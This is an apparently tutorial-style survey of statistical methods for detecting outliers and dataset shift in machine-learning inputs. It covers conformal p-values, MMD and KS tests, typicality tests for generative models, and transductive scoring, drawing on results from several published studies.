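In particle physics, the interesting collisions are too rare and too faint to single out. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (Magnani, Sesia and Solari, 2023) analyses test sets of 10,000 simulated or recorded events using anomaly scores from machine learning models. Its method tests whether a set contains any outliers and gives a lower bound, with 90% confidence, on their number, without identifying them. This method was much more informative about the presence and number of outliers than a standard procedure for flagging individual events, which limits the expected share of normal events among those flagged to 10%. This fits Donoho and Jin's result that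 this kind of flagging procedure, used as a batch test, has the same detection boundary as a test based on the maximum.

### Where real scores depart from the theory

The calculations above assume the distribution of normal scores is known. In practice the operator estimates each p-value by counting the trusted scores at least as extreme as the input's, so the size of the trusted set limits how small a p-value can be. Magnani and colleagues add 1 to both the count and the size of the trusted set, so with 2,000 trusted images no p-value can be below 1/2,001, or about 0.0005. The maximum test on 100 images needs a p-value of about 0.0005 to raise an alarm at the 5% level. Counting scores above 4 requires p-values near 0.00003, which takes more than 30,000 trusted images, and many more for a reliable estimate.

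*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) proves that sharing one trusted set also makes the p-values depend on one another. If the trusted set contains too few high scores, every p-value in the batch tends to be too small, and the excess of small p-values looks like an anomaly. The usual critical values for higher criticism assume independent p-values. *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation* (2025) describes the asymptotic behaviour of higher criticism under dependence or non-Gaussian scores as largely an open question.

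A safer way to use a count is the test in *Finding Distributions that Differ, with False Discovery Rate Control* (Lee, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2025). The operator picks a quantile of the batch's scores beforehand, say the 95th percentile, and compares it with the trusted scores. This is closely related to counting high scores, because the 95th percentile is high when about 5% of the scores are. The p-value is valid for a trusted set of any size and any distribution of scores, provided that clean and trusted inputs are exchangeable. But the test's sensitivity depends on which quantile the operator chooses, and the median would respond to a few anomalies about as poorly as the mean does.

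Heavy-tailed scores also change the comparison. Donoho and Jin consider scores with a double exponential distribution, where extreme values are more common than under a bell curve, and a shift of r log n. They find that higher criticism requires r above 2β − 1, while the maximum requires r above β. At β = 0.6 these thresholds are 0.2 and 0.6, so the maximum is at a much greater disadvantage than under a bell curve.

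### Choosing a statistic

Averaging scores across the batch suits anomalies that are weak but dense, meaning at least about √n of them in a batch of n inputs. Scoring each input alone works better for sparse, strong anomalies. The detector then raises an alarm if the highest score exceeds a threshold, which must rise with n. For normally distributed scores, "strong" means a shift of about √(2 log n) standard deviations or more, which is 3.0 for 100 inputs and 5.3 for a million. Scoring each input alone also identifies most of these strong anomalies.

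When anomalies are sparse and weak, an operator can count the moderately high scores or use higher criticism, but should expect to learn only that the batch contains anomalies. An operator who doesn't know which case applies shouldn't run every test and report the best result, because Magnani and colleagues show that choosing the classifier and test this way inflates the false-alarm rate. They also give a method for choosing both that keeps the rate under control. Below the detection boundary, the choice makes no difference, and the operator needs a larger batch or a score that better separates anomalies from normal inputs.

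## How many inputs does a test for dataset shift need?

In published experiments, tests have detected dataset shift with as few as 20 inputs and missed it with as many as 10,000. The number needed depends on how large the shift is, what share of the inputs it affects and which features the test compares.

### From a batch to a p-value

To run a two-sample test, an operator first chooses a representation, which turns each input into a list of numbers called features. For an image, these can be the raw pixel values or the softmax outputs of the classifier in use, which are the probabilities it assigns to the possible classes. The operator then computes a statistic, a single number that tends to grow as the two sets differ more, and converts it into a p-value.

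A formula gives the p-value for some statistics, but a permutation test works for any statistic. The operator pools the trusted and new inputs, shuffles them, splits them into two sets of the original sizes and recomputes the statistic. If the trusted and new inputs came from the same distribution, the real split is no different from a random one. If 12 of 999 shuffles give a statistic at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.013, where the added ones count the real split itself.

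The shuffling must keep related inputs together. In one dataset that Roschewitz and colleagues used, each mammography exam has four images. They shuffled whole exams because splitting them can raise the false-alarm rate.

### Three ways to compare two sets

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the similarity of inputs within each set to their similarity across the sets. Let x₁ to xₘ be the trusted inputs, y₁ to yₙ the new ones, and k a kernel, such as the Gaussian kernel from the X-ray example. The usual estimate is

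MMD² = 1/(m(m − 1)) Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(n(n − 1)) Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2/(mn) Σᵢ,ⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is the average similarity within the trusted set, plus the average within the batch, minus twice the average between them. When both sets come from the same distribution, its expected value is 0. If a new scanner adds 1 to the contrast of every X-ray, the similarity within each set stays at 0.58 but the similarity between them falls to 0.49, so MMD² is about 0.18. If the scanner adds 0.3 instead, MMD² is 0.017. The p-value comes from a permutation test.

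MMD compares every pair of inputs, so it takes a lot of computation on large sets. Two sets of 1,000 inputs form about 2 million pairs, and two sets of 10,000 form about 200 million. Rabanser and colleagues ran it on at most 1,000 test inputs for this reason.

An approach that takes less computation is to test each feature separately with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative distributions. With 2,000 trusted images and 100 new ones, a gap of about 0.14 gives a p-value of 0.05. But with 32 features, at least one test would give a false alarm in 81% of unshifted batches if the features were independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so the operator raises an alarm only if some feature has a p-value below 0.05/32, or 0.0016, which requires a gap of about 0.19.

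The correction is stricter than necessary when features are related. For example, a two-class classifier's two softmax outputs always add up to 1, so the second test repeats the first, yet the correction still halves the threshold to 0.025. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), who give this example in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, instead split the trusted data at random 100 times, run the test on each split and use the 5% quantile of the resulting p-values as the threshold. This threshold averaged 0.089 for their two-class datasets.

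A classifier two-sample test trains a new classifier to tell trusted inputs from new ones. The operator trains it on half of the data and measures its accuracy on the other half. If there is no shift, the accuracy should be about 50%, and a binomial test gives the p-value. With 10,000 held-out inputs, an accuracy of 51% is enough to raise an alarm. With 100, the classifier must label at least 61 correctly, and with ten, at least nine. A small batch thus gives the classifier less data to learn from while requiring higher accuracy. Koch and colleagues use a variant that compares the classifier's average raw output on the trusted and new inputs, which accounts for its confidence about each image.

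### Why extra features can weaken a test

An image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Rabanser and colleagues note that kernel tests lose power as the number of features grows.

To see why, suppose that each image has 784 independent features with standard deviation 1, and that a new scanner adds 0.3 to one of them. The squared distance between two normal images averages 1,568, with a standard deviation of 79. The shift adds only 0.09 to the average squared distance between a trusted image and a new one. The kernel depends only on distance, so the shift barely changes any of the similarities, and random variation in the other 783 features has a much larger effect on them.

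The table shows the power of two tests on a batch of 100 images when one feature shifts by 0.3. The joint test uses the squared distance of the batch mean from the trusted mean, summed over all features. An MMD test with a wide Gaussian kernel behaves in much the same way. The separate tests check the mean of each feature and apply the Bonferroni correction. (The trusted mean and spread again count as known exactly.)

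| Features | Joint test | Separate tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 32 | 28% | 46% |
| 784 | 8% | 20% |
| 3,072 | 6% | 14% |

Separate tests have the advantage here because the shift affects a single feature. If it were spread evenly over all 32 features, with the same total squared distance, the joint test would still have 28% power, but the separate tests would drop to 13%. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that the two approaches performed about equally well across their experiments, despite the heavy correction.

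A good representation therefore leaves out features that don't shift but keeps those that do, since without them a test can't detect the shift, however large the batch.

### The founding comparison

*Failing Loudly*, by Rabanser and colleagues, compared many combinations of representation and test. It used the ten-class datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, the latter a set of small colour photographs. The simulated shifts included noise, rotation, small changes designed to fool the classifier, and the removal of images from one class. Each test compared 10 to 10,000 test images with held-out normal images at a 5% significance level.

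The table gives the share of shifts that some of these combinations detected. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into fewer numbers.

| Representation and test | 10 inputs | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs, KS tests | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, KS tests | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
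| Classifier two-sample test | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Softmax outputs did best overall. They reduce each image to ten numbers, and a classifier already in use produces them without extra computation. The classifier two-sample test did worst with small batches, as expected, because it needs training data. For MMD, even an autoencoder with random weights was a better representation than raw pixels.

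These averages depend heavily on which shifts the experimenters chose. With 20 inputs, the softmax test detected the shift every time when the test set contained only one class and some of its images were distorted, but even with 10,000 it detected the faintest noise only 10% of the time. A test at the 5% level raises an alarm by chance only 5% of the time, not the 50% implied when Rabanser and colleagues describe detection rates above 50% as "better than chance". A detection rate of 25% is therefore evidence of power, but a monitor that misses three shifts in four is of limited use.

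The share of affected images also made a large difference:

| Share of images affected | 100 inputs | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection might suit the 10% case better. Their suggestion fits the theory of rare anomalies, but they did not run an outlier detector on the same data. It would probably help with strong distortions but not much with faint noise, which is also hard to see in a single image.

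Large batches also reveal unintended shifts. The tests flagged the standard split of MNIST into training and test images, which should be interchangeable. Many of the most atypical test images were sixes, and on inspection the training sixes leaned slightly further to the right than those in the test set.

### Detecting a missing class

Removing images from one class was among the hardest shifts to detect. Every remaining image is normal, so scoring images one at a time is almost useless. Even the batch test, run on softmax outputs, detected the removal only 7% of the time with 100 inputs and 70% with 10,000.

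The KS statistic explains these figures well. Each class makes up about 10% of the images. The softmax output for a class is close to 1 for images of that class and close to 0 for the others, so removing some of them opens a gap between the cumulative curves equal to the drop in the class's share. Rabanser and colleagues tried removing all of a class, half of it, and a tenth of it, which gives gaps of 0.10, 0.05, and 0.01. The table is based on the assumption that the test detects a removal whenever this gap exceeds the one needed for an alarm, after correcting for ten tests.

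| Test inputs | Gap needed for an alarm | Removals that exceed it | Predicted detection rate | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 | None | 0% | 7% |
| 500 | 0.08 | Whole class | 33% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | Whole class | 33% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | Whole class or half | 67% | 70% |

Each measured rate comes from only 30 tests (two datasets, three fractions and five random splits), so 7% is two detections.

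A better statistic would help when a whole class disappears. If the class makes up 10% of normal images, a normal batch of 100 has only a 0.00003 probability of containing none of them, so counting the images in each class would reveal the loss. When only a tenth of the class is missing, its share falls from 10% to 9.1%, and even an operator who knew which class to count would need about 8,500 images to detect the change 80% of the time. Some shifts that only a batch can reveal therefore need a very large batch, whatever test is used.

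### Matching the features to the shift

Softmax outputs contain little information beyond what is relevant to the classifier's task. They are useful for detecting shifts in prevalence (the share of each class), but can miss changes in the images that are unrelated to class.

Roschewitz and colleagues found this pattern in medical images. They compared KS tests on softmax outputs with MMD on features from several neural networks. In mammograms, with 250 exams per batch, the softmax tests detected 25% of changes in the mix of scanners. MMD detected at least 80%, except when its features came from a network with random weights. When the proportion of female patients in sets of chest X-rays changed, the softmax tests raised an alarm less than 5% of the time, no better than the false-alarm rate. When disease prevalence changed, the softmax tests did better and MMD detected fewer than half of the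 shifts.

The number of inputs needed also depends on the network that supplies the features. Tests using features from the diagnostic classifier itself often missed the change in patients' sex. Tests using features from self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels, detected it 85% of the time with 250 images and every time with 1,000. A self-supervised network trained on ordinary photographs worked about as well as one trained on medical images, and sometimes better.

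Running both kinds of test with a Bonferroni correction detected nearly every type of shift more than 80% of the time with 1,000 images. The combination can also help identify the cause. Roschewitz and colleagues estimate the batch's prevalence from the classifier's outputs, resample the trusted set to match it, and test again. If the difference disappears, they attribute the shift to prevalence. This method correctly identified prevalence shifts 85% of the time with 500 images and 95% with 1,000.

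On tabular data, softmax outputs are no longer the best input overall. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt tested ten types of simulated shift on 21 tabular datasets. With 1,000 rows, KS tests on the original columns were correct 69% of the time, compared with 54% for softmax outputs. With 100 rows, the figures were 45% and 30%. Tables usually have far fewer columns than images have pixels, and a single column is usually more meaningful than a single pixel, which probably explains the difference from images.

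With ten rows, each test used alone was right 10% to 13% of the time. A test that never raised an alarm would have done almost as well, at 9%, because each dataset contributed ten shifts and one unshifted case. The column and softmax tests combined, with thresholds adapted to each dataset, were right 22% of the time with ten rows and 75% of the time with 1,000.

### How many medical images?

Koch and colleagues varied the batch size when testing for shifts in a collection of 130,486 retinal images. For each shift, the new images came from only one subgroup of the original population, such as patients with another eye disease. The table shows how often their classifier two-sample test detected the shift.

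| Subgroup | 10 test images | 30 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other eye diseases | 36% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Lower-quality images | 14% | 29% | 81% | 100% |
| One ethnicity | 39% | 63% | 84% | 93% |
| Female patients | 6% | 7% | 8% | 4% |

The test needs more data than the column headings show. It first had to train its classifier on 1,000 trusted and 1,000 new images, so the 81% for image quality used 1,100 new images in total. The method detected the quality shift and the disease shift every time with 500 training images from each side and 500 test images. About 100 training and 50 test images from each side were enough for images too poor to interpret, which the trusted set didn't contain.

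The shift in patients' sex required far more images. Experts cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal image, and the classifier needed 30,000 training images to detect the shift 79% of the time with 500 test images. The study's other two methods failed to detect it.

A shift to a subgroup that already dominates the trusted data is also hard to detect. Latin American patients were the majority in the original collection, and a shift to only these patients took 2,000 training images to detect reliably, while 100 were enough for a shift to only White patients.

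The quality of the classifier can matter more than the batch size. With 500 test images, replacing the 50-layer network with one that had four convolutional layers cut the detection rate for the quality shift from 100% to 18%. An MMD test with a trained kernel reached 42%. This test used smaller versions of the images to save memory, but the 50-layer classifier still reached 98% on images of that size.

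KS tests on the diagnostic model's outputs need no training on new images. They detected the disease shift every time with 100 test images, although they had less power for most other shifts. An operator with only a few hundred new images may therefore do better with this simpler test if the shift affects the model's predictions.

Koch and colleagues found kernel tests weaker than the alternatives, which seems to contradict the earlier results of Roschewitz and colleagues, but the two groups used MMD differently. Koch and colleagues trained a new kernel for each shift, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues used a fixed kernel on 32 numbers derived from a self-supervised network. The fixed kernel needs no training when a new batch arrives, so all the new images can be used in the test.

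In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) used much larger batches of 5,000 tissue images, drawn from two hospitals whose scanners differed from those at the reference hospitals. For both hospitals, the MMD was about 25 times its average for batches drawn from the reference data, and a simple classifier could easily tell the new images from the reference ones. The diagnostic model lost accuracy at only one of the hospitals. Guan and Zhou tried no smaller batches, but a difference this large would probably show up in far fewer than 5,000 images.

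All of these studies built their batches by selecting images from existing collections. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* instead examined 239,235 chest X-rays that a hospital system in Ontario took before and after COVID-19 emerged. Real data like these may change gradually and in several ways at once, so the sample sizes from simulated shifts are only a rough guide.

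### Pooling scores over a window

Batch tests can also use scores for how unusual each input is. *MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2024) takes one layer of a trained classifier and multiplies each connection's weight by the activation that enters it. It averages these products over the training images of each class. A new image gets one score per class, the distance between its products and that class's average. KS tests with a Bonferroni correction then compare the batch's scores with those of normal images.

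This allows a direct comparison with softmax outputs, because the statistical test is the same and only the numbers for each image differ. Arnal and colleagues report that their scores detected changes in the images better than softmax outputs did across a variety of datasets, often by a wide margin. They found no comparable gain when only the class proportions changed. They explain the improvement by suggesting that each layer of a network may discard information, so the final outputs contain less about the image than earlier layers do.

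*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) pools a classifier's uncertainty across a window of inputs. The classifier can decline to answer when it is too uncertain, and its coverage is the share of inputs it answers. The method uses trusted data to compute a bound that coverage should rarely violate without a shift. If the classifier answers 90% of normal images, it should answer about 90 in a window of 100, with a standard deviation of 3, so answering only 80 is strong evidence of a shift.

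Counting answers at one threshold loses information, as counting alarms did in the X-ray example. The method recovers some of it by computing bounds at several coverage levels.

In the same work, KS tests were very effective on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, when a stronger classifier supplied the scores. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt tested the effect of classifier quality directly by replacing a growing share of a model's predictions with random ones. The softmax test lost power as the model got worse, especially for weak shifts and shifts that affected few rows. The number of inputs an operator needs therefore also depends on how good the monitored model is.

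## Why did detectors based on generative models turn to batches?

A generative model learns the distribution of its training data and can produce new examples from it. Many such models also assign each input a likelihood, which is its probability or probability density under the learned distribution. A natural per-input detector flags inputs with low likelihood, an idea that dates to at least 1994.

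Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that this detector can fail badly. They trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10 and then gave it images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. A flow model uses an invertible function to convert each image into an equally long list of numbers, so the image's likelihood can be computed exactly. They reported likelihood in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 and house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 values, so the average difference is about 3,300 bits, or a factor of 2³³⁰⁰ in density.

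The same thing happened with other data. A Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, small pictures of clothing, averaged 2.96 on clothing and 1.83 on MNIST digits. Models trained on celebrity faces (CelebA) and on ImageNet also gave house numbers higher likelihoods than images like those they were trained on. The effect also appeared in two other types of model trained on CIFAR-10: PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones, and a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative version of the autoencoder. But a Glow model trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods than house numbers.

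Images of house numbers and digits vary less from pixel to pixel than the training images do. They resemble the images from the faulty scanner, which had half the usual spread of contrast and were scored as more normal than images without the fault.

### Where a high-dimensional bell curve puts its samples

The same group proposed a remedy in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019). The remedy is based on the fact that the densest region of a distribution may contain almost none of its samples.

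Suppose a model's distribution is a bell curve in d dimensions, where each of the d values is independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest at the mean. But a sample's squared distance from the mean is the sum of d squared values that average 1 each, so the distance is about √d. For d = 3,072, the distance is about 55.4, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Nearly every sample is between 53 and 58 units from the mean, even though the density at the mean is e¹⁵³⁶ times higher than at 55.4.

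A model can rarely generate the inputs to which it assigns the highest density, because those inputs occupy very little volume. In a d-dimensional standard Gaussian, density falls with distance r from the mean as e^(−r²/2), while the volume of a thin shell at that distance grows as r^(d−1). Their product determines how many samples land in the shell, and it peaks at r = √(d − 1). If the mean is a plain grey image, the model will practically never generate it. Researchers found that an all-black image had the highest density of all the inputs they tried on a FashionMNIST model, but they never saw the model generate one.

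The formal definition of a typical set applies to batches. Let H be the model's entropy, which is the average negative log-likelihood of its own samples. A batch x₁ to x_M is typical if

| −(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) − H | ≤ ε

for some small ε. As M grows, the average for batches drawn from the model converges to H, so almost all of them become typical. A single sample from the bell curve is also nearly always typical, because its many independent values play the role of a batch.

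### The typicality test

The test uses the left-hand side of this formula as its statistic. Nalisnick and colleagues estimate H by the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. They draw 50 batches of size M, with replacement, from 5,000 held-out normal images, compute the statistic for each batch, and use the 99th percentile as the threshold. A test batch of the same size raises an alarm if its statistic exceeds this threshold. Because the formula takes an absolute value, both unusually high and unusually low likelihoods raise an alarm.

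The table gives the share of anomalous batches that raised an alarm. NotMNIST consists of letters in many typefaces.

| Model | Trained on | Batches from | 2 images | 10 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN | FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |
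| VAE | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 37% | 94% | 96% |
| VAE | FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | SVHN | ImageNet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

False-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 5%, against a target of 1%. Fifty batches is a small sample for estimating a 99th percentile, which may explain some of the excess.

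The square-root rule explains much of the improvement with batch size. If likelihoods follow bell curves of equal spread, Glow's 69% detection rate on NotMNIST with ten images implies a shift of about 0.97 standard deviations per image. The rule then predicts detection rates of 11% with two images and 99% with 25, close to the measured 8% and 100%.

An ordinary t-test on the same likelihoods did about as well. It detected 44% of the two-image batches of house numbers, compared with 42% for the typicality test. The gain over the original detector therefore seems to come from pooling and from treating both extremes as suspicious, more than from anything specific to typical sets. (A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test never raised an alarm on two images. Its usual large-sample formula can't give a p-value below 0.037 for so few, which would explain this.)

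### What the typicality test misses

The PixelCNN model gave letters and clothing almost the same distribution of likelihoods, so no batch size helped. The same thing happened when Glow was trained on celebrity faces and tested on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a related collection with 100 classes. The anomalous images were even closer to the training average than normal test images were. When Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images per batch.

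Nalisnick and colleagues say that the test has a blind spot because it can miss a distribution whose typical set lies inside the model's. They attribute the CIFAR-100 failure to this because CIFAR-10 is a subset of CIFAR-100. But the blind spot requires the reverse, that the test images' typical set lie inside the model's. A simpler explanation is that the two datasets have nearly equal average likelihoods, and the test compares only averages.

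*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) gives a simple example of the blind spot. It takes pairs of values from a two-dimensional bell curve and flips the sign of the second value whenever the signs differ. Each point stays the same distance from the mean, so its density under the original distribution doesn't change, but half of the plane is now empty. In 3,072 dimensions, we could similarly make every value positive. The typicality test would flag these samples no more often than normal ones, although the probability that a normal sample has only positive values is 2⁻³⁰⁷².

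They also prove that, apart from degenerate cases, every per-input score computed from the true distribution does no better than chance on some shifts. Their proof constructs shifted data whose scores have exactly the same distribution as the scores of normal data. Pooling the scores of independent inputs doesn't help against such a shift, because the batches of scores also have the same distribution. A batch test can detect the shift only by using more information about the inputs than that one score.

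In the PixelCNN experiment, Nalisnick and colleagues also ran a test of this kind, applying MMD to the gradient of the log-likelihood, which describes how the likelihood would respond to a change in each pixel. The test detected 36% of two-image NotMNIST batches and all ten-image ones. But it detected only 59% of 25-image batches of MNIST digits, while the typicality test detected all of them.

### Batch normalization as a detector

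*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (Song, Song and Ermon, 2019) uses the batch inside the model. Batch normalization is a network layer that subtracts each feature's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies a learned rescaling. The mean and standard deviation come from the current batch in training mode and from the whole training set in evaluation mode, the usual setting after training.

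Switching a trained model back to training mode hardly changes the likelihood of normal images but drastically lowers that of anomalous ones. The table shows average bits per dimension for RealNVP, another flow model.

| Trained on | Test images | Evaluation mode | Training mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.92 | 2.94 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.74 | 9.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.48 | 3.51 |
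| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.44 | 11.10 |

An example from the paper shows how this can happen. Suppose a feature is always close to −1 or 1 in the training data, so its variance is about 1, while in the anomalous data it is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, with a variance of 1/12. In evaluation mode, the anomalous values lie near the centre of the model's bell curve and get a high likelihood. In training mode, the layer stretches them by √12 to restore a variance of 1, which pushes them away from the centre. The average log-likelihood falls from −1.92 to −2.38. Both values are higher than the training data's −2.84, so in this example the drop reveals the anomaly, but the likelihood in either mode alone would not.

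Song and colleagues place each test image in batches of 64 that mix test and training images, and measure how much the image's average log-likelihood changes when the share of test images rises from 10% to 90%. The image's score is the rank of this change among the changes for training images. This scoring is transductive, meaning that each image gets its own score but the score depends on the other test images, whereas the typicality test gives one verdict for the whole batch.

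The next table compares AUROCs over images. The two-sided score measures how far an image's likelihood ranks from the middle of the training images' likelihoods. The last two columns use evaluation mode as the baseline and raise the share of test images to 90% or 15%. PixelCNN++ is an improved PixelCNN, and KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters.

| Model and training data | Test images | Low likelihood | Two-sided | Batch norm, 90% | Batch norm, 15% |
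|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealNVP, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.10 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| RealNVP, FashionMNIST | KMNIST | 0.47 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| RealNVP, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| RealNVP, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| PixelCNN++, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| PixelCNN++, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.62 |

The KMNIST and ImageNet rows are the most striking, because the likelihoods of single images are almost useless for detection there. Song and colleagues also generated images of house numbers with likelihoods close to the CIFAR-10 median, and the two-sided score failed to detect them. In a related check, switching the model to training mode raised the bits per dimension of generated house numbers from 2.88 to 328.

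These AUROCs don't show that the method can pick a few anomalies out of a mixed batch. The score is defined so that an anomalous image shares its batch with other test images from the same anomalous dataset, while a normal image is batched only with other normal images. In a mixed batch, normal images would go through the same distorted normalization as the anomalies and might also change. The 15% column doesn't show it either, because the other 85% are training images already known to be normal.

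### Is the model wrong?

Zhang and colleagues reject the typical-set explanation and attribute the high densities to model error. If house numbers had high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images, the two distributions would overlap, and no method could separate single images perfectly. They find it more plausible that sampling from the CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce a house number. In that case the correct density is zero, and any model that assigns house numbers a high density is wrong.

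The error can be tiny by the usual measures. In their example, the true distribution gives a million normal images equal probability, and the anomalies are 10,000 other images. A model that gives the anomalies 1% of the total probability already makes each one slightly more likely than any normal image. Yet its average log-likelihood on normal data is only 0.01 worse than the true distribution's, and 99% of its samples are normal. If there were only 100 anomalies, a model could make the same error with an average log-likelihood only 0.0001 worse.

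They also consider the typical set an arbitrary choice. For example, if each bit in a long sequence is independently 1 with probability 75%, typical sequences have about 75% ones. The sequence of all ones is more probable than any of them but falls outside the typical set. Replacing one typical sequence with it gives a set of the same size and slightly higher total probability, so the typical set's small size and high probability alone cannot justify calling the all-ones sequence anomalous.

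Other work supports the view that training matters. Kirichenko and colleagues (2020) found in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that flow models learn local correlations between pixels that aren't specific to the training images. Zhang and colleagues report that PixelCNN++ can learn to give chosen anomalous images low likelihoods while keeping high likelihoods for normal ones. So the model can represent a better solution, but ordinary training doesn't produce it.

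On the other side, *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) presents a typicality-based test that worked well in the usual experiments, and concludes that failures of likelihood tests aren't conclusive evidence that a model is badly calibrated. Zhang and colleagues reply that such tests may succeed by compensating for the model's errors. The benchmark results fit both accounts. The typicality test doesn't depend on which is right, because it needs only a difference in average likelihood between normal and anomalous batches. The dispute matters more for per-input scoring, because a better model could make it work if Zhang and colleagues are right.

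### Would a perfect model be enough?

In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue that even a model without error could miss anomalies, because density depends on how the data are represented. Stretching part of the scale lowers the density there and compressing it raises the density, although the data contain the same information. For instance, we could replace each X-ray's contrast with its percentile among normal images. Every value then has a density of 1, so a low-likelihood detector cannot rank the images and the typicality statistic is 0 for every batch.

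Le Lan and Dinh's argument rests on the principle that, with unlimited data, a detector should classify an input the same way after a continuous, invertible change of representation. According to a review on the blog TransferLab, the machine learning conference ICLR rejected the paper mainly because reviewers disagreed with this principle. An operator may have good reasons to prefer one representation, but Le Lan and Dinh argue that those reasons have to come from outside the density model.

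Zhang and colleagues answer that an input with zero density has zero density in any representation, so a perfect model would still detect it. Le Lan and Dinh respond that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the images makes the density positive everywhere. Zhang and colleagues assume that real anomalies have zero density under the true distribution, but they themselves call this assumption untestable.

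Le Lan and Dinh suggest scoring inputs by the ratio of two densities, one for normal data and one for a background of possible anomalies. A change of representation multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. However, it is difficult to choose the background distribution before any anomalies have arrived. One solution is to use a batch of test inputs as the second distribution. The detector that fits one bell curve to the trusted X-rays and another to the test batch does this. A classifier two-sample test learns a similar comparison without estimating either density.

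The experiments of 2018 and 2019 used small images and the generative models of that period, so their detection rates don't carry over to newer models. More recent medical-image tests by Roschewitz and colleagues and by Guan and Zhou use features from trained networks instead of generative likelihoods, so the operator still has to choose a representation.

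## How can the test batch improve the score of each input?

A per-input detector measures how far an input lies from normal data, but its designer doesn't know beforehand how the anomalies will differ from that data. If several anomalies in a test batch differ in the same way, the batch contains evidence of that shared difference, which transductive scoring uses to rank the inputs.

### Mahalanobis distance and whitening

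Detectors for neural networks usually score many features at once, such as all the activations in one layer. Some features vary more than others and many rise and fall together, so the plain distance from the trusted mean can mislead. Mahalanobis distance corrects for both problems. Its square is

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where μ is the mean of the trusted set and Σ is its covariance matrix, which holds the variance of every feature and the covariance of every pair.

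Suppose the contrast and sharpness of normal X-rays each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9. An image at +1 on both features has a D² of about 1.1. An image at +1 on contrast and −1 on sharpness has a D² of 20, because the two values rarely differ this much in normal X-rays, although neither is unusual by itself.

Whitening gives the same result in two steps. The operator first converts each input x to z = Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ), whose features are uncorrelated in the trusted data, with mean 0 and variance 1. The operator then sums the squares of these features to get D². This score depends only on the input and the trusted set, so this is still per-input scoring.

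### Finding the direction in which anomalies differ

Suppose a batch contains 1,000 inputs with 100 whitened features each. Half of the inputs are normal, and the other half are shifted by 3 standard deviations along one weighted combination of the features.

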